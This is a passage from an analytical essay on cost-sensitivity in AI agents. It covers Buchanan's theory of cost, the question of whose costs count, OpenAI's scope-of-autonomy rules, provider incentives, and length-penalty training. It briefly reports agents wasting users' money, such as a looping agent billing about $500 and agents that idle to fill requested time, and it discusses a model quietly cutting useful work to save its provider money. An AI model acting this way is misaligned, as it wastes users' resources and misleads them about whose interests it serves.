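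Bearing no costs may still mean that the model lacks something useful. A person doing a long, pointless job gets a signal to stop, even if nobody has told them what the job costs. Some models use more computation when people would need more time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning task, in which the length of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average response times across tasks. But that length is a measure of how much work a problem took, and doesn't show that anything in the model counted against doing more.

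Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter either. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may not be able to describe its own motivation, and that its reports may not predict what it does.

The human signal also has a serious drawback, because it tracks the chooser's own effort. A tired doctor may order a scan because it is less work than a long examination, and so spend more of other people's money.

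### Does a model give anything up?

A model does literally give things up. An agent that runs a six-minute test suite gives up the chance to answer six minutes sooner. If it fills its context window with a log file, it gives up the next-best use of that space, perhaps a source file that would have explained the fault. The window is like mental capacity in Kurzban's theory in this respect, and an agent disposed to finish the task has a reason against reading the log.

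That is a cost in a thin version of Buchanan's sense, but it isn't clearly a cost to the model. The agent becomes less likely to finish the task, but the user is the one who wanted it finished. The amount of context window used is also a poor guide to what the user pays.

A training penalty looks more like a cost the model bears. Developers can deduct reward for each token a model uses, and the model learns to use fewer. A person whose employer docked their pay for long reports would also write shorter ones, and we would readily say they bore the cost.

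There is also evidence that a penalty alone can produce behaviour that looks like a dislike of effort. The artificial network in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* has one part that holds habits and another that can override them. Training penalises the second part for departing from the first. The researchers gave the network the Stroop task, in which the right answer is the colour of a word's ink, even when the word names a different colour. People who can choose between two versions of this task tend to avoid the one with more mismatches. After training in the same setting, the network also avoided it, although it had no body to tire and no other task it could have been doing.

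The argument against counting a training penalty as a cost to the model is that a penalty can change the model without taking away anything it later misses or minds losing. After a run, the training software calculates a reward and uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model has no stock of reward that the penalty reduces. Similarly, a dog breeder who keeps the lightest eaters from every litter will eventually have dogs that eat little, but those dogs haven't paid for any food and needn't ever have gone hungry. One could say that the model loses its old habits, but that would be a loss *to the model* only if it had some interest in keeping them.

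Timing is also a problem. On Buchanan's account, a cost can affect a choice only at the moment of choosing, but nobody is deducting anything by the time a user runs the finished model.

A defender of the idea could answer that people are in the same position. Evolution presumably shaped the feeling of effort through losses that nobody alive today suffered, but people still feel effort each time they choose. Whether a model has a cost would then depend on what training produced in it. Training may have produced only a habit of writing short answers, which isn't a cost. If it produced a state that counts tokens against an option whenever the model chooses, then, at least for a functionalist, that state is a choice-influencing cost, and the earlier training penalty is only its cause.

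The sceptic can keep Buchanan's definition of cost and the premise that a chooser weighs only its own costs. But that premise rules out very little, since another person's loss becomes part of the chooser's cost as soon as the chooser gives it weight. The sceptic does have to drop the premise that a model gives up nothing. They can still claim that there is no good evidence that a model suffers when it spends a user's money or time, but it doesn't follow that a model can't weigh costs. It remains unclear whether a particular model weighs costs or only talks about them, and tests of its behaviour and inner workings can help to answer that.

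### Motive, information and correction

The sceptic is still right that people get something from bearing their own costs. When a shopkeeper pays too much for stock, the loss hurts, so the shopkeeper has a motive to avoid another. The loss also shows up in the accounts, which gives the shopkeeper information about what went wrong. A shopkeeper who neither cares nor learns will eventually run out of money and have to stop, which is a form of correction. The economist Russ Roberts makes part of this point when he writes that losses punish poor performance and signal failure. A model that loses nothing needs to get the motive, the information and the correction in some other way.

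Training or instructions could supply a motive. In one respect a model needs less of one than an official does, because it has no wish to spend the money on itself. But self-interest automatically grows with the loss, so losing $50 of one's own money hurts more than losing 50 cents. A trained motive grows with the loss only to the extent that training made it do so. Buchanan shows why this matters with the example of an official who must choose between two actions before knowing which of two events will happen.

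| | Event x happens | Event y happens |
|---|---|---|
| Course a | Community gains 100, official gains 6 | Community gains 20, official gains 2 |
| Course b | Community gains 50, official gains 4 | Community gains 60, official gains 5 |

The official's rewards rank the four outcomes in the same order as the community's. Yet if the two events are equally likely, the community does better on average with course a (60 to 55), while the official does better with course b (4.5 to 4). Training could go wrong in the same way if the reward ranks every outcome correctly but makes a serious failure look only slightly worse than a minor one. The model may then learn to take the wrong risks.

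Making the official's rewards strictly proportional to the community's would be better, but Buchanan doubts that it would be enough, because a small share of a large gain may be too little for the official to notice. This problem is easier for developers, because a training reward is just a number that they can make as large as they like.

Information is easier to separate from suffering. Buchanan says a past loss should affect later choices only to the extent that it changes what a person expects, and expectations can change without a loss. A doctor can learn what a scan costs from a price list. A harness could likewise show an agent the price of its last step and its total spending so far, and save a record for the next session. In the case of the agent that spent almost $500 reviewing the same data, nobody reported that the model received such a figure. An agent that did receive it might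 know its bill sooner and more precisely than many people who pay their own bills.

An agent would have much less information about what a cost means to the user than about its size. Buchanan calls an observer's estimate of a cost and the chooser's own valuation of it "categorically different." An observer who knows that a user earns $30 an hour can price a six-minute wait at $3. But the user might have spent those minutes making coffee, or they might now be late to collect a child from school. People who wait for their own programs know which it is, but an agent has to guess or ask, and asking also takes the user's time.

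Correction can come from other people. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations whose decision-makers don't bear most of the financial risk, such as nonprofits and financial mutuals, survive partly because one group proposes and carries out decisions while another approves and monitors them. Similarly, a person could approve an agent's expensive steps, and a harness could end a run that goes on too long. This stops the waste but doesn't necessarily change how the model chooses. Unlike a bankrupt shopkeeper, who can't go on buying stock, a model whose run hits a limit can begin the next run exactly as it began the last.

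Whoever corrects a decision-maker also has to recognise a mistake. In Buchanan's example, if event x has a 40% chance instead of 50%, course b becomes better for the community, by 56 to 52. Two conscientious officials could therefore choose differently because they judged the chances differently, and the result of one decision wouldn't show which of them had judged badly. Models are easier to check in this respect, because an auditor can put the same decision to a model hundreds of times while changing one price. Nobody could do this with an official, who would remember the earlier rounds.

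### Choosing without a stake

If a tired doctor's own effort can distort a decision about a scan, a decision-maker with no effort to save might weigh the patient's interests more fairly. Courts follow similar reasoning when they remove a judge who stands to gain from a case. Buchanan unintentionally gives this view some support when he argues that managers in a socialist economy, even with perfect information, would allocate resources efficiently only if they ignored their own costs and became "economic eunuchs". He writes that efficiency outside a market requires the person in charge to act as a "rule-following automaton".

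Buchanan meant this as an objection to socialism, because real managers aren't like that. A language model may be closer to his ideal official than any manager is. Such an official would need to have no personal costs, which is what the sceptic holds against the model.

Buchanan would probably not have accepted the comparison. He thought a computer could make all our choices in a world of complete certainty, but that genuine choices arise only under uncertainty, when someone has to judge the chances. Language models now routinely make such judgements, though not always well, so uncertainty no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did in 1969.

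There are better reasons to doubt that a model without a stake will be fair. Its training may have favoured thoroughness over economy, and the company that trained it may earn more when the model uses more tokens. A model can favour somebody else's interests without gaining anything itself.

An impartial agent can still misjudge how much its users value their time. Suppose it values every user's time at $60 an hour, when most would say $15. It will spend $2 to save four minutes, which it values at $4 but the user values at only $1. People who made this mistake with their own money would lose a dollar each time and might notice. Over a million such runs, the agent would waste $1 million of other people's money, in amounts too small for most of them to complain about. It would keep making the mistake unless somebody added up the losses and changed the agent or its instructions.

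## Whose costs count, and how money and waiting are compared

An agent that values everyone's time at $60 an hour has the wrong figure for most people. It can also consider the wrong people's preferences. If one person requests the work, pays for it, waits for it and uses the result, the agent can settle most questions by following that person's preferences. In many runs, different people fill these roles, and the best choice for one is worse for another.

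### When one person pays and another benefits

When a subscriber on a flat monthly fee starts a long run well within their allowance, the provider bears the cost, which can be large. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, ran some of their experiments on subscriptions and estimate that each week's use was worth about $1,200 at list prices. An agent that counted everybody's costs equally would stop once a step was worth less than the computing it used, even if the subscriber wanted more. But the provider chose to sell a flat fee and presumably expected some customers to use a lot. A waiter at an all-you-can-eat restaurant shouldn't quietly serve smaller portions to save the owner money. Similarly, the agent has good reason to skip only the steps that don't help the subscriber.

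An operator and a user can also want different things. A business that pays by the token may want its chatbot to give short answers, while its customers, who don't pay for the tokens, want thorough ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions from the operator, whom it calls the developer, above the user's. If the developer asks for brevity, the model should be brief. If the developer hasn't mentioned length, a user who asks for detail should get it, at the developer's expense. OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose those users to competitors.

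The model still shouldn't hide the limit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has capped replies at 1,024 tokens and the user wants changes throughout a longer file. The model should do the first part, mention the limit and offer to continue. OpenAI considers it a violation to refuse, or to abridge the file and leave the user to fill in the rest.

The third case is a $5 charge, which a firm would hardly notice but which might be a student's food money for the day. If the student both pays and benefits, the agent can follow the usual rule without giving their money extra weight, because a small budget already lowers how much they would pay for a result. If $5 of computing saves an hour of work, a firm that pays its engineers $60 an hour should accept the charge, and a student who values an hour at $4 should refuse it.

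Adding up dollars is more misleading when the costs and benefits fall on different people. An agent working on a student's group project could spend $5 of the student's money to save a well-paid teammate ten minutes, which the teammate values at $6. That is a net gain of $1, but the $5 probably matters more to the student than the $6 does to the teammate. Economists who appraise public projects sometimes give extra weight to poorer people's money for this reason. But an agent seldom knows what people earn, and many users would object if it guessed. It can more easily avoid the problem by asking before it spends one person's money on another.

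### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI added rules on agents' spending in September 2025, after it released an agent that could act on users' behalf, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under the first rule, an agent and its user must share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", which covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, how it should trade time against money, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI wants the scope recorded in a form that software can check, with fields such as max_cost for spending, latest_time for the deadline and allowed_tools. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope, so it can't get around a limit by delegating.

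OpenAI illustrates this with a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm. It must then keep to the agreed scope, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If a broader scope would substantially improve the result, the agent should ask for one. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users must confirm trivial steps, since people may get used to approving everything.

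The $4,000 limit would still permit a $3,900 trip when a $2,500 one would do just as well. A second rule, that the agent should minimize side effects and keep its actions in proportion to the goal, partly addresses this. OpenAI's list of side effects includes purchases and delegating to other agents, and ends by noting that "simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money". Generating tokens accounted for the entire bill of almost $500 that Albergotti's looping agent ran up in 2026, so the word "technically" makes this cost sound more marginal than it can be.

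Neither users nor developers can override OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects, but context can override its guideline on the length of answers. OpenAI's reason for that guideline is that redundant text wastes users' time, because they have to wait for it and read it, and developers' money, because they generally pay by the token. But OpenAI also tells models to take on laborious tasks without complaint, and in one example the model is expected to list every week over a period of more than five months instead of declining because the list is long.

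These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI published updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes it lists mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. It lists no changes to the spending rules, so they probably still stand. The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it.

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to relying on rules, and that help should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". They distinguish principals, such as operators and users, whose instructions the model should follow or at least give weight to, from people whose interests count although they give it no instructions. Their example of the second group is a third party in the conversation. By extension,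 the group could also include another customer who waits longer because of a long run, or a programmer who later inherits the code.

Judgement can account for costs that nobody thought to put in a field such as max_cost. Askell and Carlsmith accept that judgement is also less predictable and harder to evaluate than a rule. Software can check whether an agent spent more than $4,000, but it can't easily check whether the agent gave enough weight to the programmer's future time.

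### The provider's interest in shorter or longer runs

When users pay a flat fee, the provider saves money if the model does less. If the provider tells the model to keep answers short during busy hours, the model is following an instruction, and under OpenAI's ranking an instruction from OpenAI outranks a user's. Without such an instruction, saving capacity is a courtesy as long as the user loses nothing by it, as when an agent would learn as much from reading one file as from reading ten. The saved capacity may help other customers as much as the provider. But if the model cuts useful work to save the provider money and doesn't tell the user, it has a conflict of interest, because the user believes it is working for them.

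OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or any other provider as a goal. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should explain that the free plan may be enough instead of pushing the paid one. OpenAI's list of forbidden goals doesn't mention savings, but the list is open-ended, and a dollar saved on computing is worth as much to the company as a dollar earned. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rule as a commitment to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or time spent on its site.

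A rule for the model doesn't remove the company's financial interest from its own decisions. In January 2026 OpenAI lowered the standard thinking time of one of its models, saying that users preferred faster responses. Shorter thinking is also cheaper to provide, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. OpenAI accidentally reduced the "extended" setting too, and didn't restore it until February 4. For over three weeks, subscribers who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for the same fee.

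In November 2025, OpenAI handled a similar trade-off more openly in Codex. When users reached 90% of their five-hour allowance, Codex offered to switch them to a smaller model that would provide up to four times as much use. Users could decide whether the better model was worth running out sooner.

A provider that charges by the token has the opposite interest, and the customer can't check its count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. This crude trick would look suspicious if providers had to publish the probabilities behind each token. But the researchers wrote a program that finds longer versions that still look plausible,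 and the extra charges exceed the cost of running it.

Their work shows that providers have a motive and an opportunity to overcharge, but it doesn't show that any of them does. The researchers propose charging by the character, which would remove the gain from splitting words differently, but a provider would still earn more from a longer answer.

A provider can also earn more, without misreporting anything, by having the model reason for longer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider charges 25% more than its costs and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

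| | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's gain after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Combined gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

More reasoning quadruples the provider's profit but leaves the provider and user $0.35 worse off in total. The user stays because the only rival in the example offers a gain of less than $0.38. If a rival offered a gain of $0.80, the provider would have to go back to less reasoning or lose the user. In experiments with open models, incentives of this kind could make the market up to 19% less efficient. The researchers suggest an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, so that the winner earns more by offering better value than the next-best bidder rather than by using more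 computing.

Only the company has these two incentives, though they could influence the model through its training. But providers often sell the same model both by the token and by subscription, so training it to favor long runs would earn money from customers who pay by the token and lose money on subscribers. A provider that wanted to profit from both groups would do better to use different default settings in different products, so auditors should check those settings as well as the model.

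### A price for mistakes and a price for waiting

Once an agent knows whose costs to count, it still has to compare dollars with minutes and mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, convert them all into dollars. The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake, and the price of latency is what they would pay to shorten the wait by one second. Each answer then gets a reward, which is always negative:

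reward = −(C + price of latency × L + price of error × E)

C is the cost of producing the answer, L is the wait in seconds, and E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The best option has the highest average reward, which means the smallest total loss.

Suppose a quick answer costs $0.01, takes ten seconds and is wrong 30% of the time. A careful one costs $0.10, takes two minutes and is wrong 5% of the time. The careful answer costs $0.09 more and lowers the chance of a mistake by 25 percentage points. If the user's time is not counted, the careful answer is worth it when a mistake would cost more than $0.09 ÷ 0.25, or $0.36. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the extra 110 seconds cost another $0.92, and the threshold rises to about $4. This is the same rule used to decide whether to take one more step, with the cost of a mistake in place of V and the wait included in the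 cost of the step.

Zellinger and Thomson used the method to compare six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B reasoned at length before answering, while GPT-4.1 and two versions of Llama did not. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

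| Price of waiting | Reasoning models do better when a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.20 |
| Up to $5 a minute ($300 an hour) | $10 |
| $10 a minute ($600 an hour) | $100 |

The paper is inconsistent about these thresholds. Its abstract gives $0.01 where the results give $0.20, and its introduction gives $10 where the results give $100. The table uses the figures from the results. Even $0.20 is low, because a mistake that makes someone spend five minutes redoing the question costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

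Valuing time at a more ordinary $30 an hour also made a large difference. Zellinger and Thomson tested systems that try a smaller model first and pass the question to a large one only if the smaller one's answer seems uncertain. When waiting was assigned no cost, going straight to the large model was generally better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. When waiting was valued at $30 an hour, that threshold was $10.

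These results are for models from 2025, and OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026. Newer models have different prices, speeds and error rates, so the thresholds will have moved, but the method still works. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses should typically use the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost them more than computing does. They studied single answers that cost at most about ten cents. An agent's run can cost many dollars, so their advice needs checking before anyone applies it to coding agents.

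Putting a price on errors also raises the question of whose costs count. To estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with the average payout in a malpractice lawsuit, which they round to $500,000. Their figures imply that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which makes the price about $333 per error. That is the cost to the doctor or hospital, and it leaves out any harm to the other 1,499 patients, who receive nothing. An agent that used this figure would account for its operator's costs but ignore most of the harm to patients.

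The two researchers also define the price of error in two ways, as what the user would pay to avoid a mistake and as how much cash would make up for it. These amounts can differ for a poor user. A student with $2 left can't pay more than $2 to avoid a mistake, but might want $50 to put up with it. An agent that used the first definition would take bigger risks with the student's work just because the student was short of money.

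Waiting is harder to price with a single number. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a minute's delay might cost a hospital $1 when a model writes up medical notes, while an online shop can lose customers over a delay of a tenth of a second. Their formula puts the same price on every second, which doesn't suit someone with a train to catch at five. That person may not care when the answer arrives as long as it is before they leave, so a deadline such as OpenAI's latest_time describes their situation better than a price per minute.

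### Telling the time without a clock

To compare a wait with a sum of money, an agent has to know how long the wait will be, and a model has no internal clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes what a model could work out about time from text alone. The model isn't running between messages, so without a time stamp it can't tell whether the user took a second or an hour to reply. While it writes, it could estimate the time from the number of tokens if it knew its own speed. At 100 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens take a minute. In a mode two and a half times as fast, they take 24 seconds, and the text doesn't show which mode produced it.

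Models' estimates of how long their own work takes can be very inaccurate. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four model families, including the now superseded GPT-5, on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated the time they would need by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Their estimates after finishing could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

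Newer agents are much better at estimating how long a finished run lasted, because their runs contain clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Every transcript they examined contained some sign of the time, such as how long a command had taken. With these signs, Sol's estimates were typically off by only 7%. When the researchers removed them, Sol was typically off by a factor of more than five, mostly on short questions, and the other two models by a factor of about 2.6.

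To decide on its next step, however, the agent needs a forecast. When the same three agents predicted how long 222 tasks would take them, 63% of Fable's forecasts, 66% of Astra's and 83% of Sol's were too high. Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time on average. If an agent overestimated the six-minute test suite by the same factor, at $30 an hour it would count the wait as $9 instead of $3. It would then skip the suite for any fault costing less than about $313, when the right threshold is about $113.

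Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, but Fable less than twice as long. In one run meant to last 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked a clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

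An agent can run for the full time it was given without using that time well. The researchers could classify 158 of Astra's runs from their transcripts, and in 14 of them the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately slept. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent got the same score with the longest time as with the shortest. The agents that slept were obeying the instruction, which asked for the full period. But someone who tells an agent to work for an hour may only mean that they can spare an hour. If the agent finishes in ten minutes and then sleeps, it saves tokens but makes that person wait 50 minutes longer than necessary.

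An agent that could measure time perfectly still wouldn't know how much a minute was worth to the user. It may have some evidence about whether anyone is waiting. OpenAI tells its models to assume that they are talking to a person in real time unless there are signs that a program will receive the output, such as a required data format. That assumption is only a rough guide during a long run, because the person who typed the request may have stopped waiting and left.

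### When nobody has stated an exchange rate

An agent that doesn't know how much a user would pay to save an hour can ask, infer an answer from what it has seen, or use a default. OpenAI wants the agent to clarify the preferred balance of side effects, cost, speed and quality when practical, and otherwise to make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible situation.

Suppose a run takes an hour and costs $6 at normal speed, or takes 24 minutes and costs $12 in a fast mode. The fast mode saves 36 minutes for an extra $6. To a user who is waiting and values their time at $30 an hour, those minutes are worth $18, so the fast mode gains them $12. To a user who is about to go home, the minutes are worth nothing, so the fast mode wastes $6. If both cases are equally likely, always using the fast mode gains $3 on average compared with normal speed. Asking first whether the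 user will be waiting gains $6 on average, before counting the time the question takes. If it takes a minute of the user's time, worth $0.50, the gain is still $5.50, so the agent should ask.

The same question would be wasteful before a $0.40 test suite, because asking it costs more than running the suite. The wait for an answer also depends on when the question is asked. A user who has just typed a request can answer at once, but a question asked at midnight may hold up the work until morning. OpenAI accordingly wants agents to settle the most important uncertainties when they agree on the scope, and to avoid unnecessary questions afterwards.

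An agent can infer how a user weighs money against waiting without taking any of the user's time. If the user mentions a meeting at two o'clock, the agent can treat that as the deadline. Inferring from weaker clues is riskier, since changing only the wording more than halved GPT-4o's price for an hour of waiting in the experiment by Cedro and colleagues. Users also can't correct an assumption they don't know about. To reduce that risk, the agent can state its assumption in a sentence, for instance that it is using the slower, cheaper mode because nobody seems to need the result today.

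A default is predictable and takes no effort to apply, but somebody has to choose it, and OpenAI's guidance doesn't always settle the choice. Under that guidance, models should assume that users' preferences are like those of an average, reasonable person, and should avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved. In the example, an agent that uses the fast mode can waste at most $6, while one that uses normal speed can cost a waiting user $12. The agent should choose the fast mode if the aim is to limit the worst mistake, but normal speed if the aim is to avoid spending money without approval.

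The provider often sets the default and may gain from it. If it charges double for the fast mode, it may earn more by making that mode standard. If it charges a flat fee, it may save money by making short thinking standard. Users can protect themselves only if they can see the setting and change it. Even then, the subscribers who had chosen extended thinking in January 2026 had to rely on OpenAI to deliver it.

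## Cost-sensitivity as a preference learned in training

A developer can train a model to treat a given improvement in its chance of success as worth a certain amount of computing. Unlike a default setting, which a provider can change overnight, this tradeoff is built into the model and affects every run. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

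### From free computation to a price per token

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. An attempt that succeeds after 50,000 tokens then scores the same as one that succeeds after 500. Since extra computation doesn't lower the reward, training favours any extra step that has even a small chance of helping. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer questions about images using web searches. When the researchers removed the penalty for searching, the model soon searched on nearly 100% of questions, and its reward was only slightly higher.

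A length penalty gives each token a price:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × tokens used

If λ is 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens add a penalty of 0.1. They increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

Training often compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose two attempts succeed, using 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, and two fail, using 2,000 and 20,000. Without the length penalty, they score 1, 1, 0 and 0, in that order. With it, they score 0.96, 0.88, −0.02 and −0.20, so training reinforces the shorter success most and discourages the longer failure most. If all four had failed, their scores would differ only because of length, and the model would learn to give up sooner.

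The way the software makes this comparison can cancel out changes to the length penalty. One common method divides the differences between scores by their spread. When every attempt is correct, only the length penalty separates the scores, so doubling λ doubles both the differences and the spread, and the result stays the same. The coding company Cursor left out this division when it trained its model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason, that the division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct.

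### What a fixed penalty teaches

A given λ matches a token price only if a correct answer is worth a particular amount of money. With λ = 0.00001, 10,000 tokens offset a 10-point gain in the chance of success. If tokens cost $25 per million, those 10,000 tokens cost $0.25, and the gain is worth $0.25 only if a correct answer is worth $2.50. A model that has learned this λ perfectly will use too many or too few tokens for most other tasks and prices.

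| Value of a correct answer | Price per million tokens | Gain that justifies 10,000 more tokens | Gain the model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $25 | 10 points | 10 points |
| $50 | $25 | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| $0.50 | $25 | 50 points | 10 points |
| $2.50 | $5 | 2 points | 10 points |

The model can't correct for this because the software applies λ after the attempt ends and never includes it in the model's input. Varying λ during training doesn't help if its value stays hidden. If the software randomly deducts 0.00001 per token on half the attempts and 0.00003 on the other half, the model scores best by treating every token as a deduction of 0.00002. It learns the average penalty and can't adjust to a different one later.

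A language model can still learn to respond to the benefit of a step. *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project by Srinivasan, tested this with a tiny simulated agent that was not a language model. Without a tool, the agent could solve 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. With the right tools, it solved nearly all of them. When there was no penalty for calling tools, it used them at every level of difficulty. An agent that lost 0.10 of reward per call stopped using them on easy tasks, and one that lost 0.50 used them only on hard tasks. Srinivasan also scored the agents by deducting 0.10 per call, and the agent trained with that penalty did best.

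None of these separately trained agents had to respond to a new price, but the one trained at a price of 0.10 had learned to use tools where they helped enough to justify that price, which is more than a general reluctance to use them.

Cursor wanted similar behaviour from Composer 2, which should be quick on easy requests and think for longer on hard ones. Its penalty depends on x, a weighted total of several kinds of tokens, tool calls and turns:

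penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set how quickly the curve flattens. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty for one more unit of effort falls to a tenth of its starting level when x reaches 99. Cursor's reason for the flattening is that people notice extra effort more on a task that needs only a few tool calls. The flattening may match developers' patience, but it doesn't match what a run costs, since later steps usually cost more than earlier ones.

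Developers can set λ indirectly. In *LACONIC* (2026), they choose a target for the average length of an answer, and the software adjusts λ during training until the model's average stays near the target. The resulting λ is a shadow price, which is the value that a limit implies for one more unit of the limited resource. A tighter target generally raises the penalty on each token, even if nothing has changed for the people who pay for the tokens.

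*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model several problems at once with a shared token limit, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems, instead of penalizing each token. A long answer to the first problem may then leave too few tokens to finish the third. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calculates the effect on reward. If a concise attempt finishes all three problems and a wordy one finishes only two, and the model has a 60% chance of solving the third, the concise attempt earns 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2, more on average.

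This is closer to Buchanan's idea of cost than a penalty per token is, because a long answer loses reward only when it displaces something valuable. But it displaces another exercise in the same batch, and the calculation doesn't include the user's money or time.

### Putting a target or a price in the prompt

A model can learn to respond to different prices if training shows it a number and bases the reward partly on it. The simplest version uses a length target. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each maths problem and varied the number between 100 and 4,000. One version of the model, L1-Exact, lost 0.0003 of reward for each token above or below the target, so a correct answer that was 1,000 tokens too short scored 0.7 instead of 1.

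The model learned to keep the average length of its answers within about 3% of the target on maths problems and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. But it had learned to obey the target more than to judge how many tokens a problem needed, since it used the full length even when a shorter answer would have been enough. A second version, L1-Max, treated the target as a maximum and gained reward for finishing correct answers early. It often did better than L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards in turn on a larger model.

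A fixed target also requires the user to guess how hard the problem is. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to accept a target set as a fraction of the length of reasoning they would currently use. A request for half the usual effort can then mean a few hundred tokens on an easy problem and several thousand on a hard one. A price also spares the user from guessing, and it lets the model stop when more work is no longer worth it.

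*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the clearest account of such training in a commercial model. The prompt contains an effort number from 1 to 100, and a higher number means a smaller penalty per token. The software compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so a long attempt at level 100 isn't at a disadvantage against a short one at level 25.

DeepSeek derives the ideal length from the same principle as the rule for taking one more step. The model should keep reasoning until another token would add less to its chance of success than the penalty for that token. Each extra token usually helps less than the one before, and DeepSeek assumes this benefit shrinks exponentially. It therefore makes the penalty shrink exponentially as the effort number rises, so each extra point of effort should lengthen the reasoning by about the same amount. If one more point adds 250 tokens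 on some problem, moving from the low setting (50) to the high one (75) adds 6,250, and moving from high to maximum (100) adds another 6,250. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, and real runs can differ from it.

Raising the number from 25 to 100 made responses between 2.0 and 3.1 times as long on eight sets of reasoning problems. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, average length rose from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. At the assumed $25 per million tokens, the extra reasoning costs about $1.43 per problem, so it pays if a correct answer is worth more than about $3.54. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, so a correct answer would have to be worth much more to justify a similar expense. In coding agents, a higher number always produced longer runs, but success didn't rise as steadily.

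The model Inkling learned a similar control. When Thinking Machines released it in July 2026, the company wrote that it had trained the model to use different amounts of reasoning by changing the system message and the cost per token together. On one coding benchmark, Inkling matched Nemotron 3 Ultra's performance with a third as many tokens, which is evidence of efficiency more than of sensitivity to cost.

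Another approach is to train different models for different levels of effort and then combine them. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to one reader's notes on the report, its developers used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists for different combinations of subject and effort, then trained the final model to imitate them (distillation). This can give one model several levels of effort, but doesn't by itself show that the model will behave sensibly between them. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) instead trains one search agent to work with a range of budgets.

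### A separate price for each action

An effort number combines many considerations into one. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead gave a model separate prices for two actions. The model received questions that were often ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. It could guess, ask which team the user meant, or answer for both. Its reward was

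accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the answer

Accuracy was scored from 0 to 100. The prompt stated both penalties, with α set to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5. For instance, if asking would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when α is 2 and guess when α is 20.

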